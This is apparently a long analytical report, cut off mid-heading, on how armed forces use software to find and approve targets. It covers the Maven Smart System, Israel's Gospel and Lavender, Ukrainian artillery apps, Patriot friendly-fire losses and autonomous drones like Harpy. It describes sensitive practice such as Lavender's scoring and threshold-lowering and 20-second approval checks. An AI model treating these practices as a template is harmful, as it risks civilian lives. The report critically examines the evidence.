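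Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. That was a sound way to study her subject, how the Army built the Maven Smart System, but it was not a controlled test of staff with and without the software. She left out details of how the system works because US forces were using it. In her comparison, she doesn't define "performance" or report how many targets each group handled, how long they took or how many they got wrong.

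The 2003 figure is a bigger problem because it is close to the headcount of the whole air operations centre, while the cell itself had about 25 people a day. But comparing 20 people with 25 would understate the reduction in staff, since the 2003 cell relied on colleagues elsewhere in the building for coordinates and damage estimates. The true reduction lies somewhere between the two comparisons and can't be calculated from the published figures.

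The tasks differed as well. The 2003 cell directed aircraft against an enemy who was hiding and moving. The exercises grew from simulations to live rounds fired at practice targets, and they centred on artillery and missiles, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call much simpler to coordinate than air strikes. The exercises support a narrower claim, that a small staff can move a target through the paperwork much faster when the images, the approvals and the guns are in one system.

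Army leaders hoped to use MSS to reach a rate of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. That may be plenty for a tank that two sensors have seen in an open field, but it is very little for a house. One officer described his reviews to Manson as a rapid series of clicks on "accept".

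The evidence for claims about speed is even weaker. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that recognition models had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, five hours of work would take six minutes. CSIS reports the claim without a baseline time, a description of the targets or an error count, and the NGA had itself been producing Maven's recognition models. CSIS also writes that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it cites no test of this. Such a test would be hard to run without knowing which targets were wrong.

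### How often the software is right

Published accuracy figures are few, old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that the first product, sent to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from small ScanEagle drones, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week. Kraus writes that more than half of the software's detections were wrong in the early deployment in Somalia.

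These figures may describe different models in different places. They could also both be true of a single model, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real vehicles that the software finds or the share of its markings that are correct. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and sheds. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 markings, or 56 per cent, are wrong. An analyst worried about missing an ambush cares most about how many vehicles the software finds, while wrong markings matter more to someone choosing what to bomb.

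The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's reporting and date from early 2024 at the latest. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. A large share of its training images came from deserts, and its success rate was lower elsewhere. The summary of the tests doesn't include a false-alarm rate or whether the analysts had to review as many images as the software.

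How much the gap matters depends on how analysts and the software work together. If analysts look only at what the software has marked, they can see at most 60 of the 100 vehicles. If they also search the complete images and find their usual 84, the software might catch about 10 of the 16 they missed, for a total of 94. That total assumes that people and software miss different vehicles, and that there are enough analysts to search everything. Maven was created because there were too few analysts to do that.

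Newer models are probably better. CSIS wrote in 2026 that MSS had by all accounts improved dramatically, though it gave no accuracy figure. But GZERO Media (2026) reported in May that models trained in one environment still failed in another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that recognition models can give a wrong label with high confidence, so an operator cannot simply trust the score beside a box.

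When changing weather made a model less accurate, soldiers in the exercises noticed and asked the developers to fix it, and operators sometimes deliberately switched models off. They could do this because they knew what the pictures ought to contain. New users have less of this knowledge. In 2026, the U.S. Army said in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* that it was preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

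### The war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Officials later gave totals of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Central Command said in March that it was using a variety of AI tools but did not name them as including MSS. Manson identified MSS as one of the tools from her own sources. By September, Stanley, a former head of Project Maven, was openly crediting Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

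CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. That is hard to square with the 2003 air campaign over Iraq, which averaged about 650 aim points a day. The 38-day total for Iran averages about 340 targets a day. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because one target may have several aim points and the forces involved were different. But the 2003 campaign shows that older software and a very large staff could also sustain a high rate of bombing. If MSS made a difference, it was probably by letting fewer people do the work and add new targets faster, which strike totals don't measure.

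The totals also mix targets that planners had studied before the war with those that staff found during it. People may have identified a fixed air base and estimated the damage long before the strike, leaving little for the software to do on the day. But MSS could have supplied the detection, identification and choice of weapon within minutes for a launcher that had just left its shelter. Manson said that many Iranian targets were likely to have been on the move, but she also pointed out that the first day's thousand targets were not necessarily the work of AI.

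On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on X: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said humans would also make the final decisions on what not to shoot and when to shoot, and added that AI tools could turn work that took hours or even days into seconds. Both statements can be true because a commander can still give final approval while software shortens the work before it. Cooper didn't say which processes now took seconds, or how long the person approving a strike had to review it. Manson argued that the public would need such details, including how many independent sources staff used to confirm each target, to judge whether staff were vetting targets properly.

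The Pentagon has refused to discuss much of this, citing operational security. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a department so worried about secrecy would not be publishing daily videos of its strikes.

### A permanent programme

For most of its existence, MSS operated under temporary and experimental contracts. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He also told them to move its oversight from the NGA to Stanley's office and to put its contracts under an existing Army agreement with Palantir. He wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance. If the Pentagon applies those standards to recognition errors as well as to uptime and delivery dates, it could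 produce the missing figures.

It is unclear whether the transition has happened. In August the Pentagon named Colonel Molly Solsbury as programme director but said it was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still reported only that Feinberg had ordered the transition, and there seems to have been no public confirmation since.

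The system grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. On 1 October a new licence extended access from selected Marine Corps units to every command. NATO has its own version, which became fully operational in June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion for the 2027 budget year to widen access further. Many of these users do no targeting work. The Marines, for example, now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application.

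### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

MSS has sped up the Army's artillery more than air campaign planning. Planners still prepare the air tasking order on a 72-hour timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined what similar software could do for that process.

| Stage | Hours before the day's flying | What staff produce | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
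| Guidance | 72–60 | The air commander's directive | The study leaves this stage aside |
| Target development | 60–36 | A ranked list of targets | Give every headquarters the same current list |
| Weapons and aircraft | 48–18 | An attack plan | Gather data on weapons and crews, then schedule the aircraft |
| Orders | 18–12 | The air tasking order and its instructions | Draft the documents |

The target list closes 36 hours before the flying starts. After that, it is hard for a commander to have two dozen other buildings hit first, because each change affects tankers, escorts, radio frequencies and other missions. The few aircraft on call for dynamic targeting cannot cover that many targets. One of the two researchers watched General Franks repeatedly lose patience with this in 2003.

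The researchers think software could help most with scheduling. Delivery companies already solve a similar problem when they match parcels to vans and revise the routes for an urgent package. A program could draft an air schedule in minutes and staff could review it in a few hours, compared with the 12 to 18 hours the work takes now. The researchers do not expect software to choose weapons and tactics reliably, and they leave that to experienced crews and planners. The system they describe does not exist, so all of this is a projection from the Army's experience and from commercial software.

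In their view, writing the software would be the easier part. Much of the information it needs, such as which weapons and crews a squadron will have ready, exists only in that squadron's spreadsheets and slides. Classification rules often force headquarters to keep separate copies of a target list, and the copies stop matching. Working from separate copies is slow and dangerous. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list and another works from yesterday's copy, its planners may send an aircraft to bomb a place they are forbidden to attack. A shared, current list would protect civilians against that mistake, however well the recognition models work.

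The same researchers warn that faster tools may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still need. Staff may also stop checking facts against a second source because they assume the software has already done it. An air staff that saved ten hours on scheduling could use them to examine the targets more closely, or it could keep the target list open ten hours longer and strike more targets.

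## How do other armed forces divide the work?

Other armed forces also let software find and describe possible targets before a person approves a strike, but they built it to solve different problems. Israel wanted more targets than its analysts could produce by hand, while Ukraine wanted to get sightings to gun crews before the enemy moved. Soldiers who used the Israeli systems have described them to journalists in detail, and their accounts conflict with the official account. Public information about Russian and Chinese software comes mostly from state media, exhibitions and plans.

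### Israel: running out of targets

Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine for *‘A mass assassination factory’* that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of fighting in Gaza in 2014 and ten days in 2021. It had been striking 100 to 200 targets a day. The targets came from a "target bank", a list of precise coordinates for tunnels, rocket launchers and homes. According to a Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted 14 months into the war that began in October 2023, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it.

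In 2019 the IDF set up a targets division to speed up this work with machine learning. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that people had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. He must have been referring to quiet periods, because Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014.

The system he praised was Habsora, or Gospel, which nominates buildings and other physical objects as targets. It searches a store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts that officers call "the pool". Hundreds of algorithms each make a narrow prediction, and Gospel combines the results. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.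 An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank if it passes.

The IDF (2024) said that its Gospel system suggests which objects an analyst should research, and that the analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion independently. A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target" and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

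The IDF says it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. That is three to four times the daily rate in 2014 or 2021, and somewhat above the American average in Iran in 2026. Software was only one reason for the increase, because the IDF also widened what it was willing to strike. Half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were what it calls power targets, such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence officers said that anyone who wanted to could find some link to Hamas in almost any tower. A system that searches for such links will produce more targets when commanders accept weaker links.

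### Lavender and the 20-second check

The IDF also decided after 7 October 2023 that it could kill any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, whatever his rank. In earlier wars it had reserved such attacks for a few dozen senior commanders, and staff could build a case against each one. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024) that staff could not do this for tens of thousands of people, so the army relied on Lavender for the junior ranks.

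Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be an active militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for the same patterns in the rest of the population. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses.

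The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls this method positive-unlabelled learning in an interview with him and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock about their research (*„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, 2026). The developers have examples of the people they are looking for, but no list of people they know to be innocent. Everyone else is unlabelled, including militants nobody has identified yet. Without confirmed civilians to test the model on, it is hard to measure how often it marks a civilian. The examples may also have been poor. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told +972 that they had included civil defence workers and employees of a Hamas-run ministry in the training data.

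Staff chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak Lavender marked about 37,000 people. According to a senior officer whom +972 calls B., the number depended on the threshold, which staff lowered on days when targets ran short. Staff could then enter the names in other programs, including Where's Daddy?, which tracked people and alerted an officer when they entered their family home.

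About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each junior suspect, enough to confirm that the voice on the phone was a man's, and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Civilian harm still had to be estimated before the strike.

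The stated error rate of 10 per cent came from a check of whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries, so a person counted as correctly marked may never have fought. The sample size was a lesser weakness, since a sample of 300 would put the true rate within about three percentage points. Lowering the threshold also adds people with weaker scores, so the error rate probably rose as the list grew. At 10 per cent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would be errors, but the number killed by mistake can't be calculated from this because nobody has published how many of those marked were attacked.

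### What the Israeli military says, and what others found

The IDF rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it did not use artificial intelligence to predict whether a person was a terrorist, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (IDF). In its longer statement of June 2024, the IDF said that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer then approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also said that an entry in Lavender can never be the only basis for an attack.

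The two sides agree that a person approved each strike but disagree about what that person checked. The IDF mainly describes its rules, and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if staff broke the rules or commanders relaxed them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, suggests that the IDF meant Lavender to be a store of intelligence on people of interest but that staff may have used it to validate targets.

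The denial about prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not call it Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions. But three people familiar with Lavender later described the same kind of score to the Washington Post.

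The Post's investigation is the most useful check on +972's because its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. It confirms some of +972's claims and qualifies others. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, staff needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but this fell to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times staff only had to establish that the target was male.

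The 20-second check seems to have been real, though probably limited to certain units, weeks and ranks of suspected militants. +972's sources disagree about how long it lasted. Several said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two.

Staffing explains some of the pressure. The target centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war, according to the Post. If all of them had worked 12-hour shifts and spent five hours on each name, vetting 37,000 people would have taken more than seven weeks. At 20 seconds per name, one person could have vetted them all in about 206 hours.

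The Post also found that senior commanders received reports that didn't distinguish between an algorithm's finding and a human source's, although analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander reading such a report could follow the official procedure exactly and not know that a second source was missing.

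### A limit on civilian deaths set in advance

Under American rules in 2003, a strike with a high collateral damage estimate went to a higher rank for approval. Israeli officers described using such estimates differently. Each file in the target bank already listed the number of civilians a strike would probably kill, and headquarters then set a general limit. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer.

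Two of +972 Magazine's sources said the limit for a strike on a junior militant in the first weeks was 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths. B. said the limit dropped from 15 to five after the first week, which made it difficult to attack family homes, and that commanders then raised it again. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, also put the limit at about 15. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against the Islamic State, said he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. When the target was a low-level commander, the American limit was typically zero.

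A fixed limit saves time because nobody has to weigh each case. The IDF denies having used one and says that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

The estimates were partly automatic. According to the Post's sources, software counted people in an area using drone images and the phones connecting to nearby masts. This method can keep up with a moving population better than American tables of building occupancy. But B. said that in the first week staff didn't really count the people in each house, because they couldn't tell who was at home.

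### Israel since 2024

Later reporting also covers Lebanon but does not settle the dispute about Gaza. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) describes the killing of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison officer for Hezbollah. His relatives said that an Israeli officer phoned him in February and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with the people around him, and that he answered "alone". Israel acknowledged killing him and said that he was helping to rebuild Hezbollah's military infrastructure. His family said that he had once been a fighter but now did administrative work.

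An AI specialist who used to work with defence firms told the newspaper which data Israel could have combined to follow Turmus, including drone video of his face and car, the location of his phone and his changes of SIM card. He was explaining what such systems can do, and the newspaper inferred from his explanation that an algorithm eventually picked Turmus. The phone call shows that a person was following this strike closely, but not how anyone had judged Turmus's role.

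*Naza*, a documentary that won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, presents more testimony from Israeli soldiers. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the +972 investigations, so the film is not an independent check on them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The most useful records would show how long each review took and which sources the analyst opened.

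### Ukraine: from a sighting to a gun

Ukrainian forces have mostly faced soldiers and vehicles along a front line, where targets are often easy to recognise but soon disappear. Their best-known software therefore passes information quickly between people who have already identified the target.

In 2014, after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine, a volunteer group called Army SOS developed Kropyva, an app for Android tablets. A scout or drone operator enters the coordinates of an enemy position, and the app automatically sends them to the nearest artillery battery. It also does the ballistic calculations for aiming the gun. By 2022, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly used it.

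GIS Arta, another Ukrainian system, gathers enemy positions from satellites, radio and other sources and shares them in real time. Journalists called it an Uber for artillery because it looks for a unit within range of the target, as the taxi app looks for a nearby driver. Delta, which works on a larger scale, puts reports from many units and sensors on one map, which commanders use to decide where and how to attack. The defence ministry created it with NATO partners, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023.

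Ukrainian units have no single approval procedure for all these programs. Generally, a commander or duty officer at a unit's command post watches the drone video, compares it with the map and decides whether to order a battery or drone crew to attack. This person is often far lower in rank than the one who decides in the American and Israeli cases. Kropyva delivers coordinates automatically, but a crew still has to load and fire the gun. Separately, some drones can now complete an attack after losing contact with their operators.

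This may involve little machine learning. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish whether Kropyva and GIS Arta use it, and one expert they quote calls such programs "traditional software". The speed comes largely from connecting people, much as it did with the American coordinate translators in 2002. Griselda, a newer Ukrainian system, does use AI to extract intelligence from satellite images, social media and hacked Russian databases. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said a report reaches its user 28 seconds after entering the system, but he did not say how long anyone spends checking it.

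Ukrainian forces also use foreign software. Palantir's MetaConstellation lets them request satellite and sensor data for a chosen place and time. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, claimed in 2023 that his company's software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". That is hard to reconcile with almost every Ukrainian artillery gunner using Kropyva, unless he was counting any target for which Palantir's software supplied some of the information.

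There is good evidence that Ukrainian soldiers use these programs widely, but much weaker evidence on how often sightings are wrong or officers refuse to fire. Few Ukrainian soldiers have complained publicly about hasty approvals, as Israeli officers have. One reason may be that a wrong coordinate at the front more often leads to wasted shells than to civilian deaths, and the drone that found the target is often still overhead to show the crew where the shells landed.

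### Russia and China: plans and state media

Russia has worked on automated command systems for decades. One of them, Acacia-M, is supposed to give commanders a current picture of the battlefield and enemy positions. Russian media reported in 2018 that the army would adopt it by the end of 2019. In August 2023 the state corporation Rostec showed a version called Acacia-E, which it said could follow up to 2,000 air targets and update their positions every three to ten seconds. It is unclear whether the army uses it. Russian military writers have debated whether their forces can use such systems effectively in Ukraine.

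The RB-109A Bylina, an electronic warfare system, reportedly leaves more to the computer than any other Russian system. It detects enemy radars and radios, works out how best to jam them and informs the command, without necessarily involving an operator. Reports that Russia had used Bylina in Ukraine and lost some of the equipment there began to appear in October 2023. If the description is accurate, software chooses the target and the method, which people normally do for strikes. But jamming can stop as soon as someone notices a mistake, so an error usually does less harm than a misdirected missile.

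Most of the public evidence about China concerns institutions. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group set up a laboratory with the internet company Baidu to study AI for command systems. A professional body for command specialists formed a committee on the subject in 2018, and the electronics group exhibited a combat simulation system in Beijing in 2020. The navy has reportedly put decision-support software on a nuclear submarine. None of this shows what a Chinese commander would see on screen in a war or how long they would have to decide.

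Chinese military writers commonly describe AI as a kind of staff officer that prepares options for a commander, who makes the decision. But some have also predicted that combat will become too fast for people to follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that China's defence ministry has been working on systems that "autonomously carry out the cycle of reconnaissance, identification, strike, and evaluation". A commander could still set the objective for such a system and approve its use, but would not necessarily approve each attack.

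### Britain and NATO: connecting separate forces

Britain's plan comes closest to the American model. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services by 2027, and the defence ministry promised more than £1 billion for it. In the ministry's example, a sensor on a ship or in space detects a threat, and an F-35 fighter, a drone or a cyber operation disables it.

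The British Army's Project ASGARD links reconnaissance drones and other sensors with target-recognition software and long-range weapons. The army awarded the first contracts in early 2025 and tried the system in Estonia that May, during an exercise with NATO allies. Officials said it could cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes. Like the claim about the 18th Airborne Corps' 20-person cell, this one is based on an exercise. British officers have said that people will continue to authorise strikes, but they have published much less about which rank would do so and with what information.

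NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. It said the purchase took only six months after it stated its requirements. Staff from different countries can now work from the same target list.

Countries that share a list of targets each keep some authority over strikes. A NATO commander may approve a strike, but the country that owns the aircraft can refuse to let them take part, usually through a national representative known as a red-card holder. Countries may also withhold intelligence from the shared system. An American analyst might have access to an intercepted call that confirms a target's identity, while a colleague from another country sees only the resulting mark on the map. The colleague then has to trust the confirmation or ask for evidence that the Americans may refuse to share.

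### What depends on the kind of war

| Force | What the software produces | Who approves a strike | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Suggested buildings and scored people | A commander, after an analyst and an intelligence officer | Detailed testimony from soldiers, which the IDF disputes |
| Ukraine | Shared maps, coordinates and firing data | Usually an officer at a unit's command post | Good on use, poor on errors and refusals |
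| Russia | Battlefield pictures and jamming plans | Commanders, as far as is known | Mostly state media and manufacturers |
| China | Simulations and proposed courses of action | Commanders, according to military writers | Institutions and exhibitions |
| Britain | Detected targets matched with weapons | Military commanders | An exercise and official plans |
| NATO | A shared map, target list and weapon options | Alliance commanders, subject to national refusals | Official announcements |

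In all these forces, software contributes most by collecting and merging information. According to official accounts, a person approves strikes on people and ground targets, though the Chinese plans are ambiguous. The kind of war affects what that person most needs to check. Against an army in the field, an officer mainly has to know whether a target such as a tank is still there and belongs to the enemy, which a live picture can often show. When the enemy is an armed group whose members live among civilians, the officer has to know who someone is and what he does. A picture of a man entering a house cannot show that, so the officer depends more on records that the software has already selected and scored.

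The supply of targets matters too. A Ukrainian battery can fire only at what scouts and drones have found, and often has too few shells even for that. The IDF could get more targets at any time by lowering a threshold. One of +972's sources said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. He said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

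## Where have machines been allowed to fire without approval?

Some weapons have long fired without a person approving each shot. Since about 1980, navies and armies have let ship guns and air-defence missiles engage incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Since the 1990s, Israel has produced a drone that searches for radars and dives onto them with nobody watching. People set the conditions for these weapons in advance, and the machine picks the individual target. In 2026, reports appeared of Ukrainian and Russian drones doing the same against soldiers and in a city, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest.

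### Guns and missiles on ships

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy uses as a ship's last defence against missiles. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The crew choose manual or automatic mode and can adjust how fast an object must be moving for the gun to engage it. In automatic mode, the computer checks each approaching object's range and speed and whether its path could bring it into the ship. If the object meets these criteria, the gun fires, follows its own rounds on radar and corrects its aim. Phalanx does not exchange identification codes with friendly aircraft. A sailor can press a hold-fire control, but must first notice that the gun has picked the wrong target.

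An Exocet missile covers about 300 metres a second. If one comes over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship, it will hit in about 100 seconds. By the time it is two kilometres away, roughly the range of the Phalanx gun, less than seven seconds remain, which is too little time for an officer to study a screen, ask a question and give an order.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, works at longer range and gives the crew more choices. Officers write rules, known as doctrine statements, that combine a contact's speed, height, course, distance and identification. They decide whether a match only alerts the crew, prepares a missile for someone to fire, or launches one automatically. They keep the fully automatic setting for the heaviest attacks. A switch in the ship's control room can block any launch.

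Two US Navy incidents show the risks of keeping the Phalanx gun on standby and of leaving it in automatic mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. Stark's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody died, and navies kept using automatic mode because a missile that gets through can destroy a ship.

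### Patriot

The US Army made a similar choice on land with Patriot, whose missiles reach much further than a ship's gun. The system entered service in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft, and since 1991 the Army has used it mostly against ballistic missiles. Its computers classify each object by how it flies, predict where a missile will land and show the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

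The crew of a Patriot missile battery enter the places they must defend and the settings for each type of target. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at any object that meets the criteria unless an operator stops it, so the crew are on the loop. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's procedures in the 2003 Iraq war "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this design made sense for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and many allied aircraft were flying.

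### Two allied aircraft

Late on 22 March 2003 (British time), Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had failed. A Patriot battery detected the aircraft, and the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's.

The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary. The icon showed a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer their IFF query. They had about a minute to decide. They launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen. The crew formally made the decision, but they had little to go on except the computer's label.

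The Patriot battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The Register (2004) quotes the British defence minister Ivor Caplin describing inexperienced troops who were "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The article also includes a witness's account of another near miss, in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!"

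On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer at battalion headquarters saw the supposed missile and ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". He had not ordered them to fire, and by Scharre's account the people involved thought they could still decide whether to do so, but once the launchers were ready, the computer fired without further approval.

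### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board identified three main failings. The IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share their tracks reliably, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot's procedures, displays and software did not suit a war in which friendly aircraft hugely outnumbered enemy missiles.

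When real targets are rare, even a tiny chance of misclassifying each friendly aircraft can make a large share of the launches wrong. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is one wrongful shootdown per 20,500 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, instead divided the two shootdowns by Patriot's 11 engagements and got an error rate of 18 per cent.

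John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the losses for Major General Michael Vane, who was worried about what he called his crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced the problem to well before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the fault and trainers did not teach crews about it. Automation had gradually changed the crew's job from operating the weapon to supervising it, but training still consisted largely of drills. The Army also often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill in tracking aircraft.

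Researchers weigh the causes differently. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and the speed of automated action were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, though other safeguards might have prevented it. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the Patriot losses as evidence that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what the Army trained them to do.

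There was also a good case for the automation. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success. It therefore did not propose abandoning automatic engagement, but it wanted operators to have more control over major actions, supported by new displays, software and training. Hawley quoted the panel's call for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for exercises with confusing surprises. He also recommended giving crews more expertise, because an operator who accepts whatever the computer suggests has little real control.

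The Army then developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed, and Hawley's team helped evaluate it. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, so the intended direction of the changes is clearer than the exact new settings.

### Harpy

Harpy is a small Israeli drone with an explosive warhead. Before launch, its crew program a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The drone flies there and circles, sometimes for hours. When it detects a matching signal, it dives onto the radar and explodes. Nobody confirms the target or watches through a camera. Its buyers include China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

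Harpy is an autonomous weapon, but unlike Phalanx it does not need to react within seconds. Air forces want it because they often don't know where enemy radars are, and crews switch the radars on only briefly. A military radar's signal is also much easier to identify than a person's intentions.

Harpy's receiver cannot detect what surrounds a radar. If an army parks a radar beside a clinic, Harpy can recognise the signal correctly and still kill patients. The person who chooses the search area has to account for that risk before launch. The same manufacturer's later Harop has a camera and a link to an operator, who can choose the target and call off an attack.

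### Finishing an attack after the link fails

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot near the end of an attack, when the drone is flying low. Engineers on both sides have responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen, such as a lorry. If the link then fails, the drone tracks the target by its image and steers into it.

AI guidance raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to a CSIS study summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One guidance module costs $50 to $100. But in 2024 Ukraine bought only 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly two million it produced that year.

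A person has still approved the attack, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the same sense as Harpy, but the pilot loses the chance to cancel it. Target recognition now works at about one kilometre in combat, according to the CSIS study. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the lorry. On the front line this is a fairly small risk, and a pilot without the software might lose control of the drone altogether.

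The same study identified no drones on the Ukrainian battlefield that found, selected and attacked targets entirely by themselves. Two reports published soon afterwards challenged that finding.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

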